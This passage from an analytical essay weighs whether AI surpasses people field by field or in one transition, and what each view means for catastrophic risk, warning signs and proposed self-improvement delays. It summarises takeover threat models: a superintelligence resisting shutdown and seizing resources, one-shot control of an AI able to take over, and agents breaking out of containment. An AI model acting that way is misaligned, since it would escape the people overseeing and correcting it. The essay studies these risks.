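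| Mathematics | Lacks data for research: contest horizons were doubling every few months in mid-2025 | Probably passed: large errors on the Olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis, all too cautious | Lacks data: nobody has measured how much AI's proofs speed up later ones |
| Software | Possible: doubling times fell from 210 to 135 days, but recent horizons are too long to measure well | Mixed: errors in both directions, blurred by poor measurement | Partly passed: about 1.8 times on one task and 2 times at Anthropic, with no proof that the gains compound |
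| Freelance work | Lacks data: two readings of a capped score | Lacks data: no scored series of forecasts | Lacks data: probably weak outside programming |

No field clearly passes all three tests, and six of the twelve cells lack data. Software has the best case because it has some evidence in every column. Mathematics had more spectacular results in 2026, but it has a good case only for unpredictability, and that case could weaken if forecasters learn to expect more.

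Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Researchers could give each new model the same list of open mathematical problems with the same budget and count the solutions. OpenAI's releases in August and October don't form such a series, because the company disclosed the number of problems it had attempted only for the October release. For freelance work, forecasters could publish their predicted ranges for next year's Remote Labor Index results before anyone tests the next models on it.

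## What each conception implies for warning and catastrophic risk

It does no harm to find out late that AI has surpassed people at chess, but people would want advance warning in fields like hacking or biology, where AI surpassing them could be dangerous. How much warning they get depends on which conception is right. If AI surpasses people in nearly everything through one connected transition, they may have only one chance to handle it safely. If it surpasses them field by field, they face a series of dangers, and they may learn from each one or be weakened by it.

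### One transition, one attempt

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises Bostrom's argument for a single danger as resting on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a machine of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people so that they can't switch it off.

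A machine with bad aims must also be powerful to do much harm. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A fast, general takeoff makes such a lead more likely. If one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when AI makes research ten times faster, it will make five years of ordinary progress before the rival reaches the same point. Either the AI or the people who control it could then hold the advantage. If crossings come separately in different domains, one company may lead in hacking and another in robotics, with neither dominant.

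Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would get only one attempt at controlling an AI strong enough to take over. Engineers normally learn from failures, but researchers can safely test their control methods only on systems too weak to take over. They must then rely on those methods in the first system that is strong enough, and if the methods fail, nobody is left to correct them.

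This argument depends on a sharp boundary between "too weak" and "strong enough". Staggered crossings might blur that boundary, because a badly designed system might show its aims while it was good at hacking but still hopeless at long-term planning. People could then stop it and learn from the attempt. However, a takeover probably needs several abilities together, so the boundary could be sharp even if each ability arrived gradually. The system would become strong enough when it gained the last ability it needed, much as output in the weak-link model rises sharply when machines take over the last few tasks.

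Kasirzadeh also recounts an older thought experiment, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis seizes the Earth's resources to build more computers. In November 2026 Claude helped to prove the hypothesis without doing so. Superhuman mathematics therefore doesn't require a machine powerful enough to be a threat, which supports the domain-by-domain conception. The proof is weak evidence against instrumental convergence, though, because a system that can't take over has little reason to try.

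### Dangers that come in turn

Suppose ten fields each carry a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe when AI surpasses people in them. If these risks are independent, the total chance is about 18 per cent. If people learn enough from each crossing to halve the risk of the next, the total falls to about 4 per cent. If each crossing instead weakens society and raises the next risk by a fifth, the total is about 42 per cent. Whether a staggered transition is safer depends on whether people learn faster than the damage builds up.

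Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that many smaller disruptions from AI could weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis and contrasts it with the usual picture, the decisive hypothesis, in which one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative case, different AI systems first do local harm, which spreads through economic, political and military systems that depend on one another. The separate harms make each other worse, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, until a shock it would once have survived causes the collapse.

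Her illustration is set in 2040 and involves no superintelligent system. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and countries that no longer trust one another drift into war.

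The main objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now travel quickly, but the world also recovered from it. Her argument therefore gives a stronger reason to expect large catastrophes than permanent ones. She allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis that doesn't require the catastrophe to be permanent.

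A single transition could also bring many dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, but rejects the "all or nothing" view that everything then depends on whether AI shares our aims. It lists other challenges, including new biological weapons, drone swarms and a takeover by whoever controls the AI. Some of these would arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence could help.

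"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a scenario in which the last hundred years of history happen ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Research would also speed up unevenly, so a danger may come from a faster field than its remedy. AI might help someone design a pathogen quickly, while a vaccine would still have to go through human trials.

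### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without any collapse. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this in roughly five steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and creators.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper in these roles, and competition pushes companies and states to replace people.
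3. Institutions then have less reason to serve people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens.
4. The losses reinforce one another. AI also gives such a state more influence over culture, which makes it harder for citizens to organise against it.
5. People eventually lose the means to regain their influence, and the loss becomes permanent.

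The argument fits the domain-by-domain conception well because it requires neither a sudden jump in ability nor a machine that seeks power. It does require AI to surpass people in most of the work that institutions depend on. If a few essential tasks always need people, as in the steady-growth economy of Aghion and colleagues, those tasks would hold back growth and also protect people's bargaining power.

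The last step is the hardest to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people might remain numerous and prosperous while losing their influence, but that the loss is permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore it. Low influence at one moment doesn't prove that the loss is permanent.

A process this slow should leave early traces. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants' values shape what these teams produce, and the teams win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

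The most serious objection is that people would still own the machines. The forum post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that most people might stop earning wages, but argues that the income would go to the human owners of capital. If AI does what its owners want, it would also warn them before they lost control, and the leaders of a few states and companies could agree to prevent that loss. Power would then be concentrated in a few people rather than lost by everyone. The post's guess is that if people can align AI with their intentions, the loss of power by all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It adds that people can deal with slow problems as they emerge.

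One proposed remedy is to give everybody an AI representative. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that people might still lose ground, because companies and states may coordinate much better than individuals can. This is a good reply for ordinary citizens, but it doesn't explain how owners and rulers would lose power too. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that all humans would lose control, although most people still might.

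In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both consider only feedback that makes matters worse and treat society as a passive victim. People have fought back in the past, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Jedlička expects the mere prospect of a technological singularity to provoke upheaval, which he calls a social singularity.

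He is right that resistance belongs in any forecast, but he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and in the second step of Kulveit's argument, employers no longer need them. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when AI has surpassed people in only some fields.

### Do early crossings give warning?

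People can resist or prepare early only if they recognise what is coming. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that people would never be confident AGI was coming unless they saw such a system running. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky attributed this to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment.

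Yudkowsky expected many signs that general AI was approaching, all of them open to dispute. This is partly because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so observers learned more from Deep Blue about chess than about progress towards general intelligence. AlphaGo's more general methods impressed him more, but he saw no way to know whether they meant that general AI was ten years away. Even inventors can miss the signs. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later he helped to achieve it.

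In September 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and machines solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even those with million-dollar prizes (Aaronson, 2026). By his account, both had now happened, but people insisted that nobody had ever doubted AI could do these things and named something else to wait for, which he calls a "neverending shell game". He thinks the singularity has begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed".

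Aaronson's complaint partly confirms Yudkowsky's prediction, since people are disputing the early signs. But the complaint is weakened by his reliance on memory rather than a dated list of signs. Some people who now want different evidence may be revising their views honestly, as many did about chess. Still, Yudkowsky's selection effect explains away these signs less easily than it does Deep Blue, because similar general models produced them within a few months, so they can't all be simple tricks that work in only one field.

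Both essays mention putting away dishes, a task that shows how unevenly AI capabilities are distributed across domains. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not achieve within two years. He got only two answers, one of which was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. Nine years after Yudkowsky told that story, Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher but no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

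Even a warning sign that everyone accepted would have to come early enough to act on. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* makes this point in reply to Etzioni, an AI researcher who had proposed watching for "canaries" that would collapse well before general AI arrived. The two conceptions create opposite problems. If fields share a cause, a crossing in mathematics is good evidence that others are coming, but they may follow within months. If fields are only loosely connected, people have years to prepare, but the crossing in mathematics is weak evidence about biology. Early crossings are most useful as warnings when fields are connected closely enough for one crossing to help predict others, and progress is slow enough to leave time to prepare.

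### Hacking moves ahead

Hacking is the clearest case so far of a dangerous field moving ahead of others. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

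On the old trend, models would have reached the same level around November, so anyone who had planned by the trend had seven months less to prepare than expected. Restricting the model was a way to give defenders some of that time back.

Anthropic responded to one dangerous ability, as the domain-by-domain conception would suggest. But Mythos is a general model, and its hacking ability probably owes a lot to its skill at programming, so the danger did not come from progress in hacking alone. Successful hacks are also easy to verify. A company that trains models to write better software may therefore make them better at hacking, even if it doesn't want to.

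The case is also an exception to Yudkowsky's pessimism, since a company acted on a warning before a disaster. This was easier than it might be elsewhere because a working attack is hard to dispute, and the same ability that helps an attacker also helps a defender repair the flaw. In biology, the human body can't be patched the way software can. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists developed exceptionally fast, took most of a year to reach the public, so a seven-month surprise in biology could do far more harm.

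### Thresholds for each field

AI companies' safety frameworks are meant to specify in advance which abilities should trigger action, mostly field by field. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 revision) tracks biological and chemical weapons, computer security and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 revision) covers similar fields and adds harmful manipulation. When a model reaches a threshold in one field, the company is supposed to add safeguards against the corresponding danger.

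Automated AI research, also on these lists, injures nobody directly but could bring the other thresholds closer together in time. OpenAI's highest level for self-improvement includes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. The risk described in the framework is that new dangers would then appear faster than people could identify them. The frameworks treat most dangers as separate but allow for a common cause, much like the hybrid view in which staggered crossings lead up to a single event.

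A written threshold partly answers Aaronson's shell game, because it makes the line harder to move. People can still disagree about whether AI has crossed the line, as Anthropic and Cotra do over automated research. A company also writes and interprets its own thresholds, and it loses money if it decides that a product has crossed one.

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, fake media, lost jobs and minor cyberattacks could together do serious damage even if no model crossed any threshold. She therefore recommends two kinds of oversight. For decisive risks, she wants central control of advanced AI development, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. This monitoring would be hard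 to run, since nobody yet knows how much combined damage is too much.

### A wait before AI builds the next AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company. Amodei writes there that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain", but he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

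Amodei's most distinctive proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future leading models. A government agency could extend the wait. He wants to distinguish routine help, such as writing code to filter data, from "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

The wait would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, and at 90 days it would allow about four rounds of self-improvement a year. Meanwhile, the model could still help doctors or engineers. The rule would therefore slow self-improvement, the supposed common cause of a single event, and leave progress in other fields largely alone. It would also make a lead less valuable, since a company six months ahead could not so easily turn those months into years of progress. But it would offer little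 protection against a model that is already dangerous at hacking when the company finishes it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the idea but calculates that it would not buy much time. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the proposed wait and the 14-day version that Anthropic has said it will try:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
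|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's wording. Such small delays are plausible because companies would still use AI in their research, only with a model two or three months older. Anthropic has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks while continuing its other research. In Lifland's model, that delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

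The disagreement is mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slower progress, and probably an international agreement too, because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Lifland is right that safety requires many years, a delay of a few months would be useful for little more than practice.

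After the first essay, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows every company equally tends to keep the leader ahead. That is a stronger reason to let a public agency set the length of the wait, as the November proposal does, than to have no wait.

Even a much longer wait would do little about gradual disempowerment. Companies could go on replacing people with the models they already had.
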